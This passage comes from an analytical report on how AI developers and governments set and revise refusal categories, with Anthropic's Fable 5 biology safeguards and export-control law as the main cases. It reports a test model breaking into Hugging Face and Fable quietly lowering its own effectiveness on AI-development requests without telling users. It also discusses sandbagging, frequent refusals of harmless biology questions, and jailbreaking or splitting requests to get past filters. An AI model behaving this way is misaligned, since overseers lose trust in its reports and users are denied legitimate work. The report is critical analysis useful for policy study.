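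Officials issued the letter quickly and reversed it far sooner than they usually remove a list entry. But the restriction ended through private negotiation, so other developers learned little about what would prompt a similar letter or how to get one withdrawn. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

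An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. A developer deciding whether to take part must now consider that it could receive a letter if it refuses.

Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could instead use the 0Y521 category once it had identified which technical features of a model caused concern. Such an entry would be public, apply to every developer and expire unless officials renewed it. It would also be difficult to write because it would need a definition that fits future models without covering harmless ones, whereas the letter could simply name Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

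### China's draft list

China has taken the slower route of writing a list. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

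Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Unlike the American letter, the draft would not cover foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the company would not have to check each user's nationality, which Anthropic had been unable to do. Because foreigners could still use the model, the draft seems better suited to keeping the technology under Chinese control than to stopping misuse by individual users.

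The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

Until the list is final, the ministry also requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Officials can therefore see what companies are sending abroad while still deciding what to restrict.

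## How AI developers write and revise refusal categories

An AI developer can change what its models refuse without a vote among governments or a public comment period. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic narrowed one refusal category less than nine weeks after introducing it. It also promised, two days after launch, to stop hiding another category. Developers publish some of their reasons for choosing categories, but usually say less about how well the finished safeguards work.

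### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out a test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks an AI capability, and prepares safeguards for it, if the risk meets five criteria:

- The risk is plausible, meaning someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure it with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
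- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is "net new", meaning people could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost with tools from before frontier AI, such as those available in 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI based these partly on an earlier framework from Meta. Because the 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, a capability still counts as new even if half a dozen rival models now have it.

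Under a separate clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four categories. The company revised them in April 2025.

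| Category in 2023 | Status from April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats | Chemical and biological tracked, nuclear and radiological moved to research | Nuclear work needs classified information and scarce materials, so OpenAI cannot fully study it |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked, long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to research | Self-improvement is a distinct risk, and the other threats are less well understood |
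| Persuasion | Dropped | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |

The research categories cover dangers that OpenAI cannot yet measure well or that don't cause severe harm by themselves. They also include "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use.

OpenAI still prohibits people from using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, even though persuasion is no longer in the framework. It also still trains its models not to help with high-risk requests about nuclear weapons. The framework determines the areas in which the company must measure a model's abilities and justify its safeguards before release. A longer set of usage rules covers everything else a model should decline.

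Some critics nevertheless objected to the removal of persuasion, according to Fortune (2025). They had a point, because the criteria favour sudden disasters. Political manipulation that works slowly across millions of conversations would be unlikely to meet the last criterion, however much damage it did in total. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad overall that it had updated the document.

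OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and makes recommendations that senior management can accept or reject. A board committee provides oversight. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant, with no fixed deadline. It publishes a log of changes with reasons.

### Tying safeguards to what a model can do

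Each tracked category has two thresholds. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development and must halt development until it has specified them.

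In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Only two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

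The other reason for the rewrite was that, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it. It has since required closer monitoring of its most capable models in training, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. Any system that matches safeguards to assessed ability has this weakness, because a model that is underestimated gets weaker safeguards than it needs.

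Accounts also conflict about who now does this work at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Anthropic also ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities. It activated a stricter level, AI Safety Level 3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. Tests at the time showed that its models were well below being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so most of the biology safeguards were meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

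Anthropic previously kept its restrictions on biology narrow because tests showed little danger. By 2026 the tests could no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the evidence about current models is uncertain and that the company therefore restricted a wide range of dual-use biology "out of an abundance of caution".

### Fable 5 starts with almost all biology blocked

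Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the company was promoting the model's abilities in drug discovery. Yet Fable blocked nearly all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model (Opus 4.8 at launch), according to HLTH (2026). Researchers protested as soon as they learned of this.

Users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. One joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made", according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

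Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad block on biology requests, though it expected many false positives. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The block let programmers and office workers use Fable in the meantime. Anthropic's assessments had found that Fable could give a malicious actor significant help with biological weapons, and the company judged that the possible catastrophe outweighed the frustration the false positives would cause.

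It also argued that a narrow rule would have been hard to write. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can describe dangerous work as research of this kind, so a classifier cannot simply trust a user's stated purpose.

These are good reasons for a temporary block, as long as the company narrows it. The block mainly hurt students, biologists and people with medical questions, who got answers from a weaker model. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep improving the classifier, because it wanted to sell Fable to many of them.

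### The August revision

The classifier works from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls its constitution, that separate allowed content from content the safeguards should catch. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

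The change reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August, and the company announced it the next day. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were to get it later. Anthropic said its tests showed about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks across its products.

Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably harmless, and clearly harmless. It blocks the first two and, as a safety margin, part of the third, because a classifier that allowed everything just outside the dual-use group would sometimes let a dangerous request through by mistake. At launch this margin covered much ordinary biology. The August update greatly reduced it but did not remove it.

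Fable now usually answered patients who wanted help reading a blood test and students learning how cells divide. Doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology, molecular design, and most professional biology research and drug development stayed blocked. Anthropic had exempted many harmless uses that its first version blocked, but it had not changed its position on dual-use research.

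The 85 per cent figure describes how often Fable hands a biology request to another model. It does not measure false negatives, the harmful requests that get through.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 fallbacks under the old classifier consist of 100 from requests that Anthropic wants to block and 900 from harmless ones. If the update cuts fallbacks by 85 per cent, the remaining 150 could be all 100 of the risky requests plus 50 harmless ones, which would be a large improvement. They could also be 80 risky requests and 70 harmless ones, in which case the new classifier would be missing a fifth of the requests it should catch.

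Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, which points towards the better version, but its announcement gives no miss rate. The figure also doesn't show what proportion of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. A company might reasonably keep some details private so that attackers cannot study them, but it could publish an overall error rate from an independent test without revealing which requests got through.

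### The limit that users could not see

Fable's launch safeguards also included a restriction unrelated to weapons. The system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, said Fable would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its own effectiveness on them. Users would not be told when this happened. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.

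The provision caused an outcry among AI researchers. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using Claude's API would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits, and making it robust enough to withstand that takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic later called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

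Users could not check the claim about false positives while the limit was hidden. A researcher who got a poor answer would probably have blamed the question or concluded that Fable was bad at the subject, rather than reporting an error. Someone comparing AI models could have published misleading results. A visible fallback at least lets the user try another tool and complain.

The switch addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison, a software developer and blogger, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this class of refusals entirely. For the same danger, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for stronger security around a model that reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but does not require safeguards against misuse by customers.

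### The categories in December 2026

By December the current version was Fable 5.2. Anthropic lists three kinds of request that its classifiers should pass to an Opus model and one that they block.

| Refusal category | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Virology, toxicology, drug design, molecular design | Opus 5 answers |
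| Frontier AI development | Infrastructure for training across many machines, design of AI chips, some specialised chip software | Opus 5 answers |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Attempts to expose the reasoning behind an answer | Blocked with no fallback |

The last category mainly concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic fears that rivals will copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The company also stands to lose business if they succeed, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

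Fable's safeguards are less precise in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic says Fable can help with routine security work but warns users to expect high fallback rates. As of September 2026, the safeguards' false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development.

It charges for some blocked requests in those three categories even if the model has produced no output, which it says helps disrupt coordinated attacks. Requests in other categories, such as cybersecurity, are free if they are blocked before any output. The policy makes large-scale probing more expensive, but a biologist whose harmless question sets off the classifier also pays for the refusal.

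Users can report a mistaken block through a feedback button, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. The company does not promise to answer an individual complaint or to review a category by a certain date.

### Access for vetted users

Scientists who need the blocked capabilities can seek verified access, which at Anthropic means access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 still share an underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6 because Fable's safeguards intervened on some tasks. The difference is small on average, but the safeguards could affect a virologist's work far more than a physicist's.

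Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and a Cyber Verification Program for security teams. The biology programme was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs, but researchers can now apply. Anthropic has worked with the US government to set up Mythos access for life scientists, and the first participants have enrolled. Both programmes also cover less capable Claude models with looser safeguards.

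Customers must normally let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. Anthropic is developing an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's own systems and runs the checks there. This could matter to a drug company that doesn't want to hand over unpublished research.

OpenAI offers more than one level of access. Organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. The terms call for controls against insider misuse and a named person responsible for them, and customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

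These terms suit a large university or drug company. A small laboratory may have no one to monitor insiders, and a scientist without an institution may not qualify.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate programme that lets selected institutions receive more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks answers associated with weapons.

OpenAI went further with GPT-Rosalind, its model series for biology and drug discovery. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) says the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. OpenAI also chose not to run automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model produces them. The model is still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

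Most of the protection comes from controlling who uses the model. OpenAI examines an applicant's mission, proposed use and security before granting access, and checks applicants outside government further. Afterwards it watches for activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose, and can restrict or withdraw access. An approved vaccine researcher is therefore much less likely to be refused unexpectedly halfway through a project. But if an approved user turns out to be dangerous, OpenAI may not find out until after the model has answered.

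OpenAI also limited the training of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which did not specifically cover virology or the creation of biological threats. The model scored 53 per cent on troubleshooting laboratory protocols that experts had written for the test, compared with 44 per cent for the general GPT-5.5. On virology troubleshooting it scored 51 per cent, slightly below the general model's 54. OpenAI classed the model as High in biology but below Critical, which allowed the release to go ahead with these safeguards.

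### Evidence on classifier errors

Scientists have kept running into false positives since the August update. On 24 September 2026, the researcher Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick published a small comparison, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, at bede.im. They asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells. Diagnostic laboratories use saponin to remove a patient's DNA from a sample so that they can identify the microbes in it.

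Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, who knows the subject well, scored the best open-weight answers at 85 per cent and Opus 5's at 75 per cent. The refusal cost two cents, about half as much as a complete answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek.

This example shows that one company can block a harmless question that others answer well, but one question marked by one expert cannot show how often Claude makes such mistakes. Constantinides also described the safeguards as erratic. In a single week, Opus had refused to explain a k-mer (a short stretch of DNA of a given length) but had freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

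The refusal also shows how a category can spread from one model to the next. According to the notice Constantinides received, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. Anthropic's figures support this, since Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 per cent on a test of designing new proteins, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1. Anthropic's ordinary product line had reached a capability that the company had recently reserved for vetted users, so Anthropic applied the restrictions there too. Biology requests blocked on Fable still go to the older Opus 5.

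An independent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the opposite problem. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, tested the model after its limited release in June. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99 per cent of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66 per cent of high-risk ones. The best models on this test refuse more than 90 per cent.

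The missed requests were less worrying in a limited release than they would be in a public product. Even so, the result shows that a low false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how many harmful requests get through. SecureBio also tested a version of Sol with its learned refusals and outside filters removed. That version completed a hazardous task that the normal version refused, so the safeguards were blocking something the model could do.

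Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. If 100 of a million biology requests were high-risk, a model with SecureBio's rates would refuse 66 of them and let 34 through. It would also fail to answer 1 per cent of the 999,900 safe requests, or about 10,000, so more than 99 per cent of the requests it blocked would be safe. Real requests differ from test prompts, and nobody outside the companies knows how many are harmful, but most blocked requests would still be safe under most plausible assumptions.

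### Research whose purpose nobody could establish

Measuring either error rate requires knowing which requests are harmful. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five biology cases in which the company investigated at length and still could not be sure whether the requests were harmful, and its safeguards treated the five cases very differently.

| Research | What the biology safeguards did |
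|---|---|
| Grant proposal to study changes that make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant proposal on how smallpox-related viruses evade immunity | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A collection of venom toxins for designing painkillers and other drugs | Largely allowed it |
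| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it |

The chikungunya proposal could have contributed to better vaccines against a virus that causes weeks or months of severe pain and has no licensed treatment. Anthropic became suspicious because civilian researchers were apparently going to do the work at a military institute. That detail came from the surrounding documents, so a classifier that screened only the biology would not have accounted for it.

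In the bird-flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimated that the weak models had mostly provided clerical help with planning and data analysis, and took this as evidence that its safeguards limit how much help a determined user can get. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on the company's own estimate.

In the toxin cases, the classifier did what its rules required, so these were not errors in the usual sense. Anthropic had designed the category to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these cases involved trained scientists working on new compounds. Fable's broader category covers toxicology and molecular design and would presumably have caught much of this work, but it would also have caught a company developing painkillers.

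Anthropic banned the accounts. It could do so without deciding whether the research was hostile because the users had evaded its ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic said it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, so the headline of The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is stronger than the evidence. Partly because of this uncertainty, the company also withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, the newspaper reported.

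Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that the only safe way to provide advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The five cases support the first claim fairly well. The second needs more evidence, because scientists at recognised institutions did some of this work, and a vetting programme would have to decide which institutions to trust. Anthropic also sells the access it recommends. Outsiders cannot reassess its judgments without the withheld details.

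The cases also do not show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of the five involved Fable or Mythos. That is consistent with strong safeguards on those models, but Fable was available for less than three months of the period covered, and a company can only report the misuse it detects.

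The investigations did lead to new safeguards outside biology. After finding people using Claude to develop software for rockets, drones and other conventional weapons, Anthropic introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had used Claude to research suppliers and draft documents for purchases that European trade controls restricted. Anthropic said this was hard to detect because each request, such as a price enquiry, looked mundane.

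### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted safety measures to keep up with development. Existing models, including Fable 5.2, remain available.

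Amodei also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), pretraining will start in January instead of November, and the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

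In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude filter and improved the filter while people used the model. Under the release pause, it intends to improve the filters before releasing the next model. Biologists and security researchers may then face fewer mistaken blocks, but everyone else will have to wait for the model, including the programmers whom the June approach was meant to serve. Because the pause concerns general release, it appears to allow Anthropic to give a new model to vetted customers sooner.

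*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei, in the same essay, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also wanted rules to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Until such rules exist, Anthropic itself will decide when its filters are good enough to end the pause.

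## Which revision practices suit AI refusal policy

AI developers can revise their refusal categories without anyone else's consent, so they have little use for silence procedures or annual plenaries. But they face some difficulties that licensing offices don't.

### Where the comparison holds and fails

Refusal policies resemble control lists most closely in drafting. Whoever writes a refusal category or a control-list entry has to describe something dangerous in words that others will apply to cases the writer never saw. AI developers can more easily meet Evans's requirement that a definition last until the next revision, because they can revise sooner.

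The analogy with export control holds less well for applying the rule. A licensing officer examines an item with fixed properties and a named buyer, while a model answers within seconds, often without knowing who is asking. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that deciding whether information is export-controlled usually takes an expert hours and depends on the recipient. Sending the information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while giving it to a South African in the United States may count as an export. A user can lie about nationality and location. After the June 2026 order against its models, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Such data would help a company obey a rule about foreigners, but nationality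 is weak evidence of whether someone means harm.

A user can ask follow-up questions, rephrase a refused request or split a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts. A safeguard that judges each request separately may miss the project. However, developers can keep records of what a user asked and look for patterns, whereas an export licensing office may learn little about an item after delivery.

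Both kinds of control weaken when people can get the same thing elsewhere. With AI, this can happen within months, once a rival's model or an open-weight model answers requests that a developer's model refuses.

Publishing the rules is also riskier for an AI developer than for an export-control agency. Exporters need the exact text of a control list because they have to apply for licences. Some will design products to fall just outside it, as Nvidia did, but redesigning a chip takes time. Someone trying to get round a refusal category can reword a request and test it at once.

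### Proposals to apply export law to AI answers

Some lawyers argue that American export law already covers what models write. As researchers at the Law Reform Institute explain in Just Security, the law controls information needed to develop or produce certain items, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The institute tested models from four leading American developers with help from a specialist in arms-export rules. Asked only straightforward questions, every model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category of defence equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules.

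On this reading, the developer is the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be responsible even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information would not always protect the developer, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and a private answer to one person is not a publication. But a developer cannot reliably classify every answer, and blocking everything the rules might cover would make its models much less useful. The article therefore recommends that the agencies issue guidance that is strict about the most sensitive technologies, is more flexible about the rest, and accounts for what foreign models can do.

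Other lawyers doubt that the law reaches so far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, accepts that some outputs are arguably controlled "technology" but finds it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. He wants Congress to decide whether advanced models need licences and to set standards and a process. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable order notes that the government restricted whole models without identifying any controlled output. An answer that a model has not yet written is at most potential access to technology, which the Commerce Department has said is not a release. The Constitution may also limit the government's options, since the First Amendment may give model outputs some protection (Mark and Scher 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

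The institute's test shows that the models can produce sensitive information, but not whether a developer exports something each time a foreigner gets an answer.

Other proposals concern the transfer of models themselves. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All*, from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests using existing catch-all controls. If American officials thought an unlisted model might help someone develop a missile, they could tell its exporter that it needed a licence. SIPRI suggests new list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, but warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. A general chatbot's wide range of uses also makes it hard to write a control-list entry for one, so for now developers make most decisions about individual answers.

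### How quickly a category goes out of date

The drift factor used earlier for computer thresholds gives a rough idea of how often developers should review their categories. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that the length of task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. With a 12-month lag, the drift factor is 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, so a category written for models capable of one-hour tasks would apply a year later to models capable of ten-hour tasks. Over the eight weeks or so that Anthropic took to narrow its biology block, the factor is less than 1.5.

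The estimate of tenfold growth is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The task lengths were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

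Task length is still a poor proxy for how much a model could help someone cause harm. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the trend comes from those whose answers evaluators can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill, and may wait weeks to learn whether a step worked. The trend is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works.

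Even for office and research work, benchmarks may overstate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The scale of benchmark scores is also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. A small rise in score may reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. A model that can do tasks ten times as long may be no more useful to a poisoner, or it may manage the one step that had been stopping him.

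The drift factor is therefore more useful for deciding when to review a category than what it should cover. A category can also become outdated in two ways at once. A developer's newest model may be able to do more harm, which favours a broader category. Meanwhile, freely available models may catch up with the developer's older models, so refusals by the older models achieve less.

### A rule for deciding what to block

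A developer deciding whether to block a class of request can start with four estimates:

- p, the share of requests in the class that are harmful
- u, the added chance that a harmful request leads to actual harm if the model answers, given what the user could get elsewhere
- H, the size of that harm
- B, the benefit lost for each harmless request the model refuses.

On average, answering a request in the class adds an expected harm of p·u·H, while refusing it costs (1−p)·B. The developer should block the class when

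p·u·H > (1−p)·B

If a weaker model answers blocked requests, B is only the difference in value between its answer and the stronger model's. A good fallback therefore reduces the value lost by blocking. It can also lower u, because its answer is one of the user's alternatives.

The table applies the rule to three kinds of toxicology question. All the numbers are invented.

| | Treating a poisoning | How a toxin affects nerve cells | Purifying a toxin |
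|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| u | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| H | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| B | $5 | $20 | $50 |
| Expected harm from answering | $0.10 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost of refusing | about $5 | about $20 | about $50 |
| Decision | Answer | Answer | Block |

The middle column shows how uncertainty about H can dominate the result. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the harm would be $10 billion and a 10 per cent chance that it would be $1 trillion. The expected value of H is then $109 billion, so the expected harm from answering rises from $10 to $109 and the developer should block the questions. More than nine-tenths of the expected harm comes from the $1 trillion case, which the developer considers unlikely.

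A developer can learn more about u by testing how much a model helps people beyond what they can already find. If tests showed that u was a tenth of the original estimate, the expected harm would fall to $10.90 and the developer should answer. Collecting more requests will not settle whether to answer, because catastrophes are too rare to show up in a company's records.

A developer can also misuse the rule by choosing a very large H. If it treated H as certain to be $1 trillion, even questions about treating a poisoning would fail, because the expected harm would be $10 and the benefit only $5. The developer should therefore explain in writing how an answer in that class could lead to harm on the scale it estimates.

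People disagree about whether controls should depend on how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts controls on models that give an adversary something new with controls on any model that has a sensitive capability. Controlling what is already available everywhere burdens users and denies attackers little. But nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a capability is new may act too late. Hoefer adds that the capability approach is easier to administer, so officials may gradually adopt it.

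Including u is the better default for refusals, since a developer can quickly tighten a category that proves too loose. But if every developer treats the others' answers as a reason to answer, u may look small to each of them even though they could reduce the harm by refusing together.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar trade-off in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They assess a request by how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. They base these judgments more on the request's technical content than on the user's stated intent. They also warn that broad topic bans hold up poorly when attackers disguise requests or split them up. The rule above shares this weakness. It treats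 each request separately, so a developer also needs to watch for dangerous combinations.

### Criteria, review dates and expiry

Developers should write down what puts a request in a refusal category and what would take it out. Wassenaar's criteria let a government argue that an entry no longer belongs on the list. Without a test for removal, keeping a category is usually the safest choice for the person responsible. OpenAI has published similar criteria, but they determine which dangers the company tracks, not which questions its models refuse.

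Criteria show which estimate people disagree about, even when they don't settle a hard case. Evaders could read them, but would learn much less from the reason for a category than from the exact boundary of a classifier. Hoefer makes a similar case for government standards. The Commerce Department's AI centre already tests advanced models, but no published standard specifies which findings should lead to which restrictions.

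Each category also needs a review date. Wassenaar's proposal form has a space for one, and a developer could set one whenever it adds or changes a category. At METR's rate of progress, the drift factor is about 1.8 after three months and 3.2 after six. Quarterly reviews would make sense for cybersecurity, but categories that depend on laboratory work could probably wait longer.

American officials have often let select-agent reviews run late, and a company about to release a product may do the same or rush the review. Reviews should therefore be triggered by events as well as by scheduled dates. Such events could include a new model, a serious jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards), an open-weight model with similar abilities, or a surge in complaints. These triggers will probably matter more than the schedule, but publishing the dates makes a late or missed review easier to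 notice.

Expiry dates suit emergency refusal categories better than permanent ones. A single Wassenaar member might end an expiring control by refusing to renew it, but a company can renew its safeguards on its own. An expiry date would have suited the block on biology that was in place when Fable launched, which Anthropic always meant to narrow.

If a refusal category expires automatically, the safeguard might lapse because nobody has finished its replacement, or an attacker might wait for the expiry date. The developer should therefore have to either narrow the category by that date or renew it and publish its reasons. If it does neither, the block should stay in place and the missed deadline should be public. Categories covering help with known weapons should have review dates but should not expire.

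### Tiers and exemptions

Graded tiers suit AI refusal policy especially well because they let a developer protect against a dangerous use without refusing everyone. The developer can give a full answer, leave out sensitive details, use a weaker model or reserve the full answer for vetted users. Blocking can hold back important research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results on protein design and analytical chemistry, both part of early drug development, while the company's most capable model was blocking life-science research.

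Too many access tiers would confuse users, just as CDC feared that separate rules for botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it would confuse laboratories. Vetting also favours large institutions, and someone who steals an approved account gets its privileges. A few clear tiers are worth having if small laboratories and independent researchers have a realistic way to apply.

Exemptions for defensive and clinical work are harder to design, because anyone can claim to be a nurse or a security tester. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure by purpose, but they could rely on governments to investigate suspicious exporters. A model usually has only the conversation to go on. A developer could instead follow Linder and colleagues and define an exemption by what the answer contains. Such an exemption could cover an explanation of which antidote to give, which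 helps a doctor and is of little use to a poisoner, but not instructions for keeping a toxin stable in the air.

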